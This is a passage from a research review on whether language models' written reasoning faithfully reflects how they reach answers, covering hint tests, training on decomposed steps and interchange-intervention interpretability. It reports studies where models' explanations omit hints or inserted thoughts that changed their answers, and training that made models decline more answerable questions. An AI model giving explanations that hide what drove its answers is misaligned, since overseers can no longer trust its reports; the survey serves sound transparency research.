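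Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that more than two-thirds of the altered samples contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If that proportion applies to factored decomposition, the model changed its answer about half as often as it would have by always following the altered steps.

The separate contexts may also have reduced the hint's influence simply by leaving it out. In another of the paper's experiments, users described themselves and their views, then asked about philosophy, politics or research on language processing. With factored decomposition, 14.7% of answers disagreed with the user's view, compared with 4.7% for chain of thought. A model unaffected by the user's views would disagree about half the time. Radhakrishnan and colleagues do not count this as a gain in faithfulness. The model openly discussed the user's views in its reasoning, so nothing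 was hidden, and its answers probably agreed less often under factored decomposition because the sub-questions left out who the user was.

The same loss of information is more useful when a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question, because the date a band formed, for example, doesn't depend on what the user thinks. Fewer answers are then influenced by something the explanation leaves out. But the model is no better at reporting the hints that do influence it.

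### Relying on the text and being explained by it

A model can rely heavily on its written steps and still give a misleading explanation. Suppose a user suggests that The Shins formed after Paramore, and the model writes that The Shins formed in 2006 and therefore answers "No". Correcting that date would change the answer, so this reasoning would do well on tests that alter its steps. But the false date came from the user's suggestion, which the reasoning doesn't mention. Something like this may explain why decomposition in one context did well on tests that insert mistakes and badly on tests that add suggestions.

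Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, describe tests like these as a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness. But reliance on the written steps is necessary only for the narrower claim that the model got its answer from them. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the model has settled on its answer isn't always unfaithful. For example, a model could recall both dates internally, settle on "Yes", and then write down the dates it had used. Cutting that text short wouldn't change the answer, although the text would be accurate.

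Reliance scores also depend on how much help a model needs. Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight tasks, scoring reliance from 0 to 1. On algebra problems, the model got 28% right without written reasoning, and its reliance score when mistakes were inserted into the reasoning was 0.52. On easy science questions, it got 96% right without reasoning, and its reliance score was 0.07. A smaller, 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large one did on seven of the eight tasks. Reliance was also lower on easier sums than on harder ones. A low score may therefore mean only that the question was easy for the model.

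Bentham and colleagues take this criticism further. They studied a simpler score that Lanham and colleagues had used as a substitute for the full tests, namely how often a model gives the same answer with and without chain of thought. Weak models can score high on this measure of unfaithfulness just because they favor one option letter. Bentham and colleagues therefore divided the score by how often the model chose the same letter after they shuffled the options:

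normalized unfaithfulness = (same answer with and without reasoning) / (same letter after shuffling)

The result was closely related to accuracy across models and tasks (*R*² = 0.74), so they doubted that it measures faithfulness. They argue that higher accuracy should not automatically make a model's reasoning count as less faithful.

However, the division may produce much of that relationship, since the original score was almost unrelated to accuracy (*R*² = 0.025). Suppose two models each give the same answer with and without reasoning 90% of the time. A weak model that nearly always picks A might also repeat its letter 90% of the time after the options are shuffled, so its normalized score would be 90/90, or 1. A strong model that chooses among four options by their content would repeat its letter about 25% of the time, so its score would be 90/25, or 3.6. The strong model would look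 far less faithful, although both rely on their reasoning equally often.

These criticisms affect comparisons between models or tasks more than comparisons between prompting methods. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the same model and questions for every method, and the two methods that kept everything in one context were almost equally accurate. Differences in ability or difficulty therefore can't explain the increase from 9.6% to 28.7% in how often answers changed after a mistake. Factored decomposition was less accurate, though, which may have made its answers easier to change.

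*How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that language models rely on decompositions more than on free-form reasoning. It compares five prompting methods, including question decomposition, on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own output, often changed its answers after a mistake, which Yeo and colleagues attribute to its weak performance on the questions. Smaller versions of Llama 2 also changed their answers more often than the largest one, 70.6% of the time against 61.2% in one comparison.

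Researchers have also compared these tests with people's judgments of individual explanations. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) reports agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. On logic questions, across four models, the inserted-mistake test scored between 6 and 30, and the test that cuts the reasoning short scored between −15 and 13. A later audit of that benchmark, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), found that knowing whether the answer was wrong identified "unfaithful" reasoning at least as well as any automatic measure did. Among wrong answers, none of the measures did detectably better than chance.

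These results are a serious problem for using the tests to judge a single explanation. They are weaker evidence against the tests themselves, given Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgments of faithfulness. Annotators may have labelled some explanations unfaithful because the arguments were bad.

### When the reasoning leaves out a hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) criticize the hint test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that an explanation can omit an influence without being unfaithful, because any short account of a large computation has to leave things out. They gave three small models hints, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and looked at cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful because they didn't mention the hint.

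They then tested whether the models would mention the hint if given more attempts. One model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But if the attempts were independent, a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of them would still have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. A user normally sees only one explanation, and in most cases that explanation would not mention the hint. More attempts made little difference with two other hints, one placed in the prompt's metadata and one that marked the suggested option with black squares.

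A better argument comes from measuring how the hint affects the answer. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability of the suggested answer given the prompt *x* and the reasoning *c*. Adding the hint changes the prompt to *x*ₕ and the reasoning to *c*ₕ. The effect then has two parts:

- direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)
- indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The researchers measure the direct effect by adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The reasoning therefore influenced the models' answers rather than only justifying them afterward.

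This shows that the models used their reasoning, but the omission is still harmful because readers can't tell from the explanation whether the professor's opinion changed an answer. The imaginary answer about The Shins would also have an indirect effect, because the user's suggestion affects the answer through the false date. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. They also acknowledge that the language model they used to detect mentions of the hint did so poorly, with 36% precision and 31% recall, though their main findings held when they kept only explanations without any of the hint's words.

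Current reasoning models write long passages of "thinking" before a shorter visible answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that they mention hints that influenced their answers more often than ordinary models do. But the rate depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the cases where it influenced the answer, whereas Yanda Chen and colleagues had reported 39% in 2025. The later study used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may also have changed between the studies.

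How often a model appears to acknowledge a hint also depends on whether a person reads its thinking or its visible answer. *Lie to Me* counted acknowledgments in the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the thinking with the answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model. The thinking mentioned the hint in 87.9% of cases, and the answer mentioned it in 32.9%. The second study counted keywords, so some of these mentions may not admit that the hint had any influence.

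Models may also fail to report that their own written thoughts affected their answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that inserting text into models' thinking, such as an instruction to avoid naming Lincoln, reliably changed their answers, but the models seldom mentioned the inserted thought when asked to explain those answers. Qwen3-235B mentioned it only 17.9% of the time when the thought was extreme. An insertion test would score these models as relying on their reasoning, even though their explanations omitted the inserted thoughts.

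Models' stated reasoning can be unfaithful even without artificial, planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models justified biased answers and took illogical shortcuts in response to ordinary questions. Reasoning models did so too, but less often than others.

### Does the advantage hold for newer models?

No study seems to have compared all three methods from Radhakrishnan and colleagues on the reasoning models of 2025 or 2026. Yeo and colleagues came closest in 2024, with an older model. They scored faithfulness together with robustness to rewording and usefulness for training another model. Their own method, which samples several chains of thought and picks one that fits the question and answer, scored best overall, ahead of question decomposition.

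They also give a reason to doubt that separation always helps. In a preliminary experiment on two datasets, they compared one model trained to write both an explanation and an answer with a system in which one model explained and another answered. Swapping in an unrelated explanation affected the single model more. This shows that a model can make less use of an explanation when another model wrote it, although the experiment didn't test factored decomposition, since the answering model saw the whole question and a free-form explanation.

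More recent tests of single methods find large differences between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 frontier models on sentiment classification and school mathematics. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, individual reasoning steps were necessary to the answer less than 18% of the time. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning relied on their steps more. Turning on a model's reasoning mode didn't always increase this reliance. On the sentiment task, Grok-4's steps were necessary even less often with reasoning mode on (1.4%) than with it off. Frontier models can judge sentiment without any steps, so low reliance on that task isn't surprising.

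*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of a fixed format. It tested a prompt that takes a model through set steps when retrieved documents may contradict what the model knows. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, inserting a mistake lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 28.0%, a relative loss of 64.1%. With three Claude models, the relative loss was between −3% and 7%, although the prompt also made their answers more accurate. The same format can therefore help two models even if only one of them depends on what it writes, so the tripling Radhakrishnan and colleagues observed in one model may not occur in others.

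The same experiment shows a weakness in truncating reasoning to test whether a model relies on it. *LIFT* (2025) recommends truncation because it avoids unnatural or inconsistent steps, which might disturb a model in ways unrelated to its reasoning. But stopping Gemini after the second step lowered its accuracy to 32.6%, below the 44.7% average for answering without documents or steps, probably because the model was left with an unfinished output format. If so, part of its apparent reliance was an inability to answer in the middle of a procedure. Factored decomposition could have the same problem when its last call receives an incomplete set of sub-answers.

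There is better evidence on the loss of accuracy. In the comparison by Madhwal and colleagues, GPT-5.1 was 4.0 points less accurate when it answered sub-questions in separate contexts than when it answered them all in one. This is almost the same as the 3.8-point difference in 2023, though some smaller models did better with separate contexts. The models in this comparison received hand-checked decompositions, but in practice a model usually has to write its own, and Madhwal and colleagues found that weaker models do this less reliably.

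## Does training on steps make explanations more faithful?

Thayaparan and colleagues proposed Break and R3 as training data, in the hope that systems which learned from human steps would reason in those steps. Researchers have since used steps in training in three ways:

- *As text to reproduce*: the model learns to write the steps and then the answer.
- *As a procedure to execute*: the model answers the steps one at a time, and training adjusts it according to the result.
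- *As behaviour to reward*: the model writes its own steps, and training reinforces the ones that pass a check.

### Learning to write steps

Suppose a training example has a question *q* with its documents, steps *r* and an answer *a*. Ordinary training lowers this quantity:

loss = −log *p*(*r* | *q*) − log *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*)

The *p*(*r* | *q*) term falls as the model gets better at writing the annotator's steps, and the *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*) term falls as it gets better at predicting the answer from the question and the steps together. Neither term requires the answer to depend on the steps, so a model that already finds 1999 by looking beside the band's name can learn to write the two Guns N' Roses steps and keep using that shortcut.

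A model trained on Break can especially easily write the steps without using them to answer, because the steps contain no results. After writing "the year that Guns N' Roses performed a promo for #1", the model still has to find the film and the year. In MuSiQue, the last intermediate answer is also the final answer, so a model can copy it. The final answer then depends on the written steps, but the model may have found that intermediate answer by a shortcut. In both datasets, the gold steps nearly always fit the gold answer, so the model never sees a different step lead to a different answer.

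An example from *LIFT* shows how hard it can be to tell from a model's written steps whether its answer depends on them. The question was whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, an energetic dance music, at a funeral. Qwen3-4B wrote four sensible steps about upbeat music and somber funerals. Replacing any one of them with an irrelevant fact, and letting the model continue from there, left the probability of its answer unchanged. After training meant to increase the answer's dependence on the steps, the model wrote three very similar steps, but replacing any one of them made the original answer about 20 times less likely.

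Higher accuracy doesn't show that explanations are more faithful either. *DAIS* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on linked intermediate questions and answers produced more correct answers than training on final answers or on ordinary chains of thought, but its experiments mainly measured accuracy. As *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out about prompting, such gains might come from the visible steps, from the extra computation that writing them allows, or from changes in the model's hidden states.

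### Training on Break's steps

Kangda Wei and colleagues trained models on Break's HotpotQA and DROP items for *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022). They used BART, T5 and UnifiedQA, which are small and long out of date. One question asks who co-founded View Askew Productions and produced numerous movies starring Jason Lee. The models received it in one of three main forms:

| Form | What the model received |
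|---|---|
| No steps | the question |
| Explicit steps | who co-founded View Askew Productions; who produced numerous movies with Jason Lee; who is in both #1 and #2 |
| Operator tokens | "select" and "intersection", followed by the question |

With explicit steps, the model answered them one at a time, as BreakRC does. Wei and colleagues also tried variants, such as shuffling the operator tokens or showing the model all the earlier steps and answers.

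When the models trained on all the data, no method beat training without steps, though most did about as well. On DROP, for example, T5 got 33.7% of answers exactly right with operator tokens and 34.0% without. The basic explicit method did clearly worse, and adding operator tokens to it didn't help.

Training traces the error in a neural network's output back through the calculations that produced it and adjusts the network along the way. The error can't pass back through an intermediate answer, because that answer is a piece of text the model has chosen. Training therefore adjusts only how the model answers the last step. Break has no gold intermediate answers, so the earlier steps have no training signal of their own.

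This could also make explanations less faithful. Suppose a model answers *True Lies* to the first Guns N' Roses step. The last step is then to find when the band performed a promo for *True Lies*, but the training label is still 1999. Examples like this would teach the model to give the right year whatever film appears in the question, instead of relying on its answer to the earlier step. Wei and colleagues did not test for this. R3 and MuSiQue have gold intermediate answers, which would avoid the problem because researchers could train every step separately and fill in the correct film.

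Wei and colleagues also looked at how much training data makes steps unnecessary. On HotpotQA, they compared models trained on whole questions with models that answered Break's steps without that training. Training on whole questions worked better after 100 to 250 examples for UnifiedQA and 250 to 500 for T5. They conclude that steps help only when data is scarce. But the comparison shows only that a few hundred training examples helped more than steps without training. It doesn't show whether steps would help a model already trained on, say, 100 examples.

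### How errors spread

To see why answering step by step did worse, Wei and colleagues read 50 errors from the version without training:

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or invalid annotation | 42% | The model answered "Kevin Pollak", but the dataset has only "Kevin Elliot Pollak". |
| Error propagation | 40% | The model wrongly took Deerhunter for a Christian rock band, then answered that both bands in the question were. |
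| Wrong last step | 18% | The model named Kwok Kin Pong as born before Edison Chen. |

Most of the annotation problems are scoring failures rather than reasoning failures. Of the other 29 errors, 20 came from an earlier mistake that carried into later steps. The true number may be higher, because the example of a wrong last step seems to belong in the same category. In the paper's intermediate answers, the model swapped the two men's birth dates, and "Kwok" follows correctly from the swapped dates.

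Error propagation lowers accuracy, but it is expected in a system that uses its steps. After the model misclassified Deerhunter, its final "yes" followed from that error, and readers of the record could find the mistake. If wrong steps never led to wrong answers, the steps would have no influence on the answers. Training a model only for accurate answers may therefore teach it to rely less on its steps, at least while they are often wrong.

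### Did the models learn the steps anyway?

Wei and colleagues conclude that models "can learn decompositions implicitly even with limited data", but their results could also come from models learning shortcuts. Being given the steps wouldn't help a model that already worked out internally who co-founded the company and who produced the films. It also wouldn't help a model that ignored the steps and matched a few words. Min and colleagues had shown that HotpotQA offers many shortcuts.

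Shuffled operator tokens worked about as well as tokens in the right order, although the order of operations is much of what the tokens convey. This is a further reason for doubt, because the models may have ignored the tokens altogether. Testing the parts separately after training, as Jiang and colleagues did with UnifiedQA, would have been more informative.

A later paper, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), concluded that models need lots of training data to learn to answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of A's father?" without writing out the steps. The comparison isn't exact, because T5 and UnifiedQA had already been trained extensively before they were trained on Break, but a few hundred examples seems very few for learning this.

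*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained a model on single facts and two-step questions, some with written reasoning and some without. Extra training objectives encouraged the model to represent the bridge entity, which links the two facts, internally before answering. The model still did not learn to combine facts without writing the steps, so learning to write a step doesn't necessarily teach a model to carry it out internally.

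### Rewarding steps that the documents support

More recent studies train models on steps they write themselves. The model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Two studies from 2026 apply this method to multi-hop questions, and both call steps "faithful" when their text is grounded or consistent.

Gui and colleagues used MuSiQue's gold decompositions to build the reward in FaithRL. For a question about when the original artist of "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died, a language model turned the gold sub-questions and answers into two statements: Freddie Mercury wrote the song, and he died in 1991. A judge then checked whether such statements supported each sentence of the trained model's reasoning. Training reinforced only the supported steps in responses that scored above average, and discouraged only the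 unsupported steps in those that scored below average.

FaithRL also changes the reward for answers. A correct answer adds the model's pre-training-run rate of wrong answers to the score, a wrong answer subtracts its rate of correct ones from before the run, and declining to answer an answerable question scores zero. Before FaithRL training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 59.2% of MuSiQue items correctly and 16.3% incorrectly. At those rates, a correct answer would add 0.163 and a wrong one would subtract 0.592, so answering would score better on average than declining only if the model was at least 78% likely to be right.

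The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while rewarding answers alone brought no meaningful improvement. The effect on accuracy depends on which questions one counts, because some have no answer in the documents and the correct response is "I don't know":

| Qwen2.5-7B | Rewards for answers only | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, three datasets | 82.8% | 82.4% |
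| Wrong responses, three datasets | 14.4% | 7.3% |
| Answerable MuSiQue questions: right | 65.9% | 54.2% |
| Answerable MuSiQue questions: wrong | 23.5% | 9.1% |
| Answerable MuSiQue questions: declined | 10.6% | 36.7% |

FaithRL made models more cautious, which may be a good trade for some uses, but they answered fewer answerable questions correctly than models trained only on answers. This held for both models and all three datasets in the study. The step rewards were not the main cause of the caution. The new answer reward alone gave 79.8% correct and 8.8% wrong responses, and adding the step rewards improved both figures.

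When the paper checked its own assumptions on 39,876 MuSiQue questions, the number of responses that a judge considered strictly faithful throughout fell from 14,355 before training to 10,208 after it. This drop is hard to reconcile with the large rise in supported steps, unless the standards for the two checks were quite different.

Even with a perfect judge of support, FaithRL could reward a model for writing a step it doesn't use. If FaithRL discouraged the model from writing *True Lies*, the model could start using *End of Days* to find the year, or it could write *End of Days* and still find the year some other way. Both responses would get the same reward.

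### What the judge approves

Liu and colleagues used a method called CRAFT to train models on 20,000 questions, half from MuSiQue and the rest from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. In the full version of CRAFT, a response contains a plan, a list of relevant documents, the reasoning and an answer. Training rewards the response separately for following the format, citing the right documents, giving the right answer and satisfying a judge. The judge checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, cites only the listed documents, makes claims that those documents support, and leads to the answer.

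These are the results for a model with seven billion parameters, where "approved" is the share of responses whose reasoning the judge considered consistent overall:

| | MuSiQue, exact answers | Approved | 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact answers | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.8% | 58.5% | 57.9% | 76.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.0% | 51.2% | 62.7% | 79.0% |
| Rewards without the judge | 51.5% | 82.0% | 76.5% | 94.7% |
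| All rewards | 53.1% | 83.9% | 78.2% | 96.8% |

So rewarding consistent reasoning didn't hurt accuracy here. But the judge's reward added only about two points to each measure, and the other rewards produced almost all the improvement. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce text, was much less reliable. It lowered the approval rate in eight of the 12 combinations of four response formats and three datasets.

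The smaller models show more clearly that a model can learn to satisfy the judge without learning to answer the questions, or to answer them without satisfying the judge. In a format without a plan, the judge approved 90.8% of the smallest model's responses on MuSiQue, up from 1.5% before training, although none of its answers exactly matched the gold one. In a format without a document list, a three-billion-parameter model got 31.9% of MuSiQue answers exactly right, but the judge approved under 1% of its responses.

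The same judge model provided the training reward and the final scores. Its decisions agreed with human ones 93% of the time on 500 responses from the largest model, so bias in the judge is unlikely to explain the main results. However, the humans checked the same properties of the text as the judge, and Liu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their measure recovers the model's internal computation.

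### Testing the steps after training

No published study seems to have trained a model on gold decompositions and then altered the model's steps to see whether its answers changed, so the central claim in Thayaparan and colleagues' proposal has not been directly tested. FaithRL used gold decompositions but tested only whether evidence supported the steps. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) altered facts from human-written decompositions to evaluate faithfulness metrics, not to train a model.

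Paul, West and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment in *Making Reasoning Matter*. They trained one small model to write steps and another to answer from the question and those steps. Then they replaced the steps with ones that pointed to a different answer and measured how far accuracy fell. On StrategyQA, it fell by 19.4 points for a model trained only on answers and by 32.2 points for one trained with steps. On another dataset, QuaRel, the drops were 19.4 and 29.2 points.

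This gives the proposal some support, but the answer-only model had never learned to use steps, so its weaker response is unsurprising. Paul and colleagues also noticed that in multiple-choice tasks the steps often contained the answer, and the model learned to copy it. The steps came from GPT-3, and using StrategyQA's human-written decompositions instead would have brought the experiment much closer to a direct test.

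Paul and colleagues then added examples with altered steps, which gold-step data lacks. Their method, FRODO, trains the answering model to give the usual answer after correct steps and a different answer after altered ones. The fall in accuracy on StrategyQA grew to 39.9 points, or 34.6 without the training on altered steps. FRODO also answered more questions correctly with unaltered steps. These models are old, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't examine the internal reasoning process.

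*LIFT* trains a model on its own reasoning instead. Software replaces one step with an irrelevant fact, the model continues from there, and training favors continuations that make the original answer less likely. Before training, replacing a step on StrategyQA made Mistral-7B's original answer only about 1.07 times less likely on average. After training, it made the original answer about 2 times less likely, and accuracy rose from 77% to 84%. The model also relied more on its reasoning in two tests that the training had not targeted, which is reassuring because a model can improve on one test of faithfulness without improving on others.

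The paper reports no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral-7B's score on school mathematics fell from 50% to 41%. Training without the correct final answers increased reliance on the reasoning further but lowered accuracy much more. Qwen3-8B got 39% of the mathematics questions right, compared with 87% under the standard version of *LIFT*. The method may cause part of this trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy. To protect accuracy, it puts the correct answer after some of the altered reasoning, which teaches the model to disregard a bad step. Leaving those answers out teaches it to follow bad steps, which makes the explanation more faithful but the model less useful.

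*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* reports that fine-tuning can improve faithfulness and efficiency, as the paper measures them, without lowering accuracy. Here too, the training targets how the model uses its steps rather than how closely they resemble human ones.

There is limited evidence that learning to write steps can change how a model computes its answer. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) trained an eight-layer network on two-step facts and traced how information moved through it. When the training included written steps, the network developed a two-stage process that matched them and could handle new kinds of combinations. Natural questions offer many more shortcuts, so the result may not carry over to them. Researchers can also train a model's internal states directly, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) did.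 This is similar to how Subramanian and colleagues supervised the outputs of their modules.

MuSiQue already has the data needed for a direct test. Researchers could train three copies of one model on the same questions, the first with only answers, the second with gold steps and intermediate answers, and the third with steps written by a language model. They could then replace a bridge entity with another one from the documents and see which copy's answers changed to match.

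## Can steps be checked against a model's internal computation?

Replacing a bridge entity in a model's written reasoning tests whether the model uses the text. But models can also work out intermediate answers without writing them down. To compare a decomposition with these unwritten steps, researchers have to change the model's internal state.

A neural network processes a question through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Anyone with access to the network can overwrite some of these numbers before it produces an answer. If a step graph is faithful, some of these numbers should represent each intermediate answer, and changing them should change the final answer as the graph predicts. For the Guns N' Roses question, replacing the internal representation of *End of Days* with that of another film should change the model's answer to a year connected with that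 film.

### Swapping one intermediate result

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a general method. They start with a program that might describe the network, search for the places where the network might represent the program's intermediate results, and then test each place with an *interchange intervention*. Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third:

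1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. It answers 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6, and copy its internal state at the place that might represent the sum of the first two numbers, which is now 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but paste in the copied state.

If the hypothesis is right, the answer is now 9 + 3, or 12. If that place represented only the first number, the answer would be 4 + 2 + 3, or 9. When the program correctly predicts the result of every such swap, it is a *causal abstraction* of the network, a simpler description that behaves the same way under intervention.

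Real networks seldom pass every test, so researchers measure how often the predictions are right. Let *b* be the input the network is answering and *s* the input that supplies the replacement. *P*(*b*, *s*) is the program's answer after the swap, and *N*(*b*, *s*) is the network's:

interchange intervention accuracy = (pairs where *N*(*b*, *s*) = *P*(*b*, *s*)) / (all pairs)

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* treats a program as a faithful interpretation of a network if it predicts with perfect accuracy how the network answers when values from one run are pasted into another, citing Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. It gives an example of a small network that gets every answer right but fails this test. The network should answer True only if both of its inputs are True. It computes one value for each input, adds them, and answers True if the total is above 1. Each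 value also depends slightly on the other input. When both inputs are True, the values are 0.50 and 0.55, but when only the first is True, its value is 0.45. Pasting 0.45 in place of 0.50 gives a total of 1.00, so the network answers False, although the program predicts True because the pasted value also came from a True input.

Six of the 32 possible swaps go wrong in this way, so the accuracy is 81.25%. A network that always answered False would still score 75%, because False is correct for 24 of the swaps, so accuracy means little without a baseline. Geiger and colleagues partly dealt with this in 2021 by paying special attention to swaps that should change the answer.

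Their main experiment used a difficult artificial task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model based on BERT, an early language model, got 88% of the answers right. For almost every intermediate step of a logical program for the task, they found a place in the network that behaved as the program predicted on a substantial subset of examples. The subsets were much smaller for a simpler network that got 46% right. These results partly support the program, but they tested each step separately, not the whole program at once. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) later extended the theory to sequences of swaps, where one replacement depends on the result of another. Testing a step graph with several intermediate answers would require such sequences.

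The same experiment shows that finding information in a network doesn't establish that the network uses it. Geiger and colleagues also trained *probes*, small models that predict an intermediate result from the network's internal state. The probes succeeded at nearly every location tested, but swapping the state had the predicted effect at only a few.

### Two ways to count the same objects

A swap can show which of two valid decompositions a model follows. For Break's question "How many objects other than cylinders are there?", Wolfson and colleagues accept both removing the cylinders before counting and subtracting the number of cylinders from the total.

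Suppose a picture has seven objects, three of them cylinders, so both programs return 4. A second picture has nine objects, two of them cylinders. The table shows what each program predicts for the first picture after a swap:

| Result copied from the second picture | Remove, then count | Count both, then subtract |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 |
| number of cylinders (2) | 4 | 5 |
| number of objects (9) | 4 | 6 |
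| set of objects left after removing the cylinders (7 objects) | 7 | 4 |

Changing the cylinder count to 2 gives 5 only if the model subtracts. A model that removes the cylinders might also represent their number, and a probe might find it, but changing that number would not affect the answer.

Some swaps can't distinguish the programs. If a swap makes the model miss one of the three cylinders, both programs return 5, since both begin by finding the cylinders. Researchers therefore need to choose swaps for which the candidate programs return different answers. Other valid programs may still fit the results. For example, a model that picks out the non-cylinders directly, without finding the cylinders first, would match the first program on every row of the table. A swap that makes the model miss a cylinder would distinguish these two, because it would change the answer only in a model that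 finds cylinders.

This is a bigger problem for verification than for scoring predicted steps, where a metric can accept equivalent decompositions. A model that fails the test for the gold steps may be following another valid decomposition. A model may also pass only because nobody tried the swap that would have ruled out the gold steps.

### Looking in the right place

A failed swap can also mean that the researchers changed the wrong numbers. Networks often spread one value over many neurons, and a single neuron can contribute to several values. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore rotates the internal state into new coordinates before swapping part of it. The method learns the rotation that makes the network's behaviour best match the program's.

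A good match is weaker evidence when the search has more freedom in choosing a mapping. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any program, some mapping matches the two if its complexity is unlimited. In untrained language models with random weights, their mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a task about which person in a sentence receives something. The mappings could also match the program to small trained models that were unable to do the task.

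With a flexible enough mapping, then, a model that removes the cylinders could appear to subtract them. Allowing only simple linear mappings, such as rotations, avoids this problem but might miss results that the network represents in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose how complicated a mapping should be. A sensible precaution is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If the program fits the copy equally well, the match is not evidence of what the trained model learned.

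Even without this problem, one network may match several programs, as Sutter and colleagues note, citing earlier work. A network might also use different procedures for different inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) therefore combines several programs to describe one network, again measuring faithfulness by interchange intervention accuracy. For Break, the most accurate explanation might be that a model subtracts for some pictures and removes objects for others.

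### Searching for the bridge entity

Most research on multi-hop questions inside language models uses short prompts with one bridge entity and no documents, so the model has to recall both facts. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They tested three Llama 2 models, which are now long out of date, in two ways:

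- *First step*: They compared the prompt with a similar one that did not describe Stevie Wonder, for instance because it named "Thriller" instead. In about 70% of cases, the original prompt made his name more prominent in the model's internal state.
- *Second step*: They changed the internal state to make his name more prominent still. In about 60% of cases, this brought the model's answer closer to the one it gave when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother.

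Both effects occurred in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. But two unrelated effects with rates of 70% and 60% would occur together 42% of the time, so the overall figure isn't evidence that success at one step goes with success at the other. The tests also counted any change in the right direction, however small, so the 40% is not the share of questions that the models answered by following two steps.

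The results varied widely by type of question. For up to 23% of the 52 types, both effects occurred more than 80% of the time. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked at when each entity appears in a model's internal computation. One prompt was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the performer is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They first removed prompts that a model could complete without the song's title or without the word "performer", since those suggested a shortcut. They then used Patchscopes, which copies an internal state into a second prompt that gets the model to describe that state in words.

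In the six models tested, the bridge entity could be recovered from the state at the word "Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases. The range was similar for questions the models got right (46% to 75%) and those they got wrong. For correctly answered questions, the final answer could be recovered at the end of the prompt 71% to 86% of the time. It usually appeared at a later layer than the bridge entity, which is the order expected from a two-step decomposition. In one 40-layer model, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the answer at layer 16.9.

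Biran and colleagues suspected that models sometimes find the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the knowledge needed for the second step. They tested this by copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, so the model could process it again. This corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and which of two places in the prompt they used. A question counted as corrected if any combination of layers worked, so a user could not get this improvement in practice.

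These results fit a two-step process, but recovering "John Lennon" from an internal state doesn't show that the model used that information to answer. The direct test is to replace the representation of Lennon with that of another performer and see whether the answer becomes that performer's spouse. Anthropic researchers ran a test of this kind in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its internal representation of Dallas led to one of Texas, which led to Austin. When they replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the model answered Sacramento.

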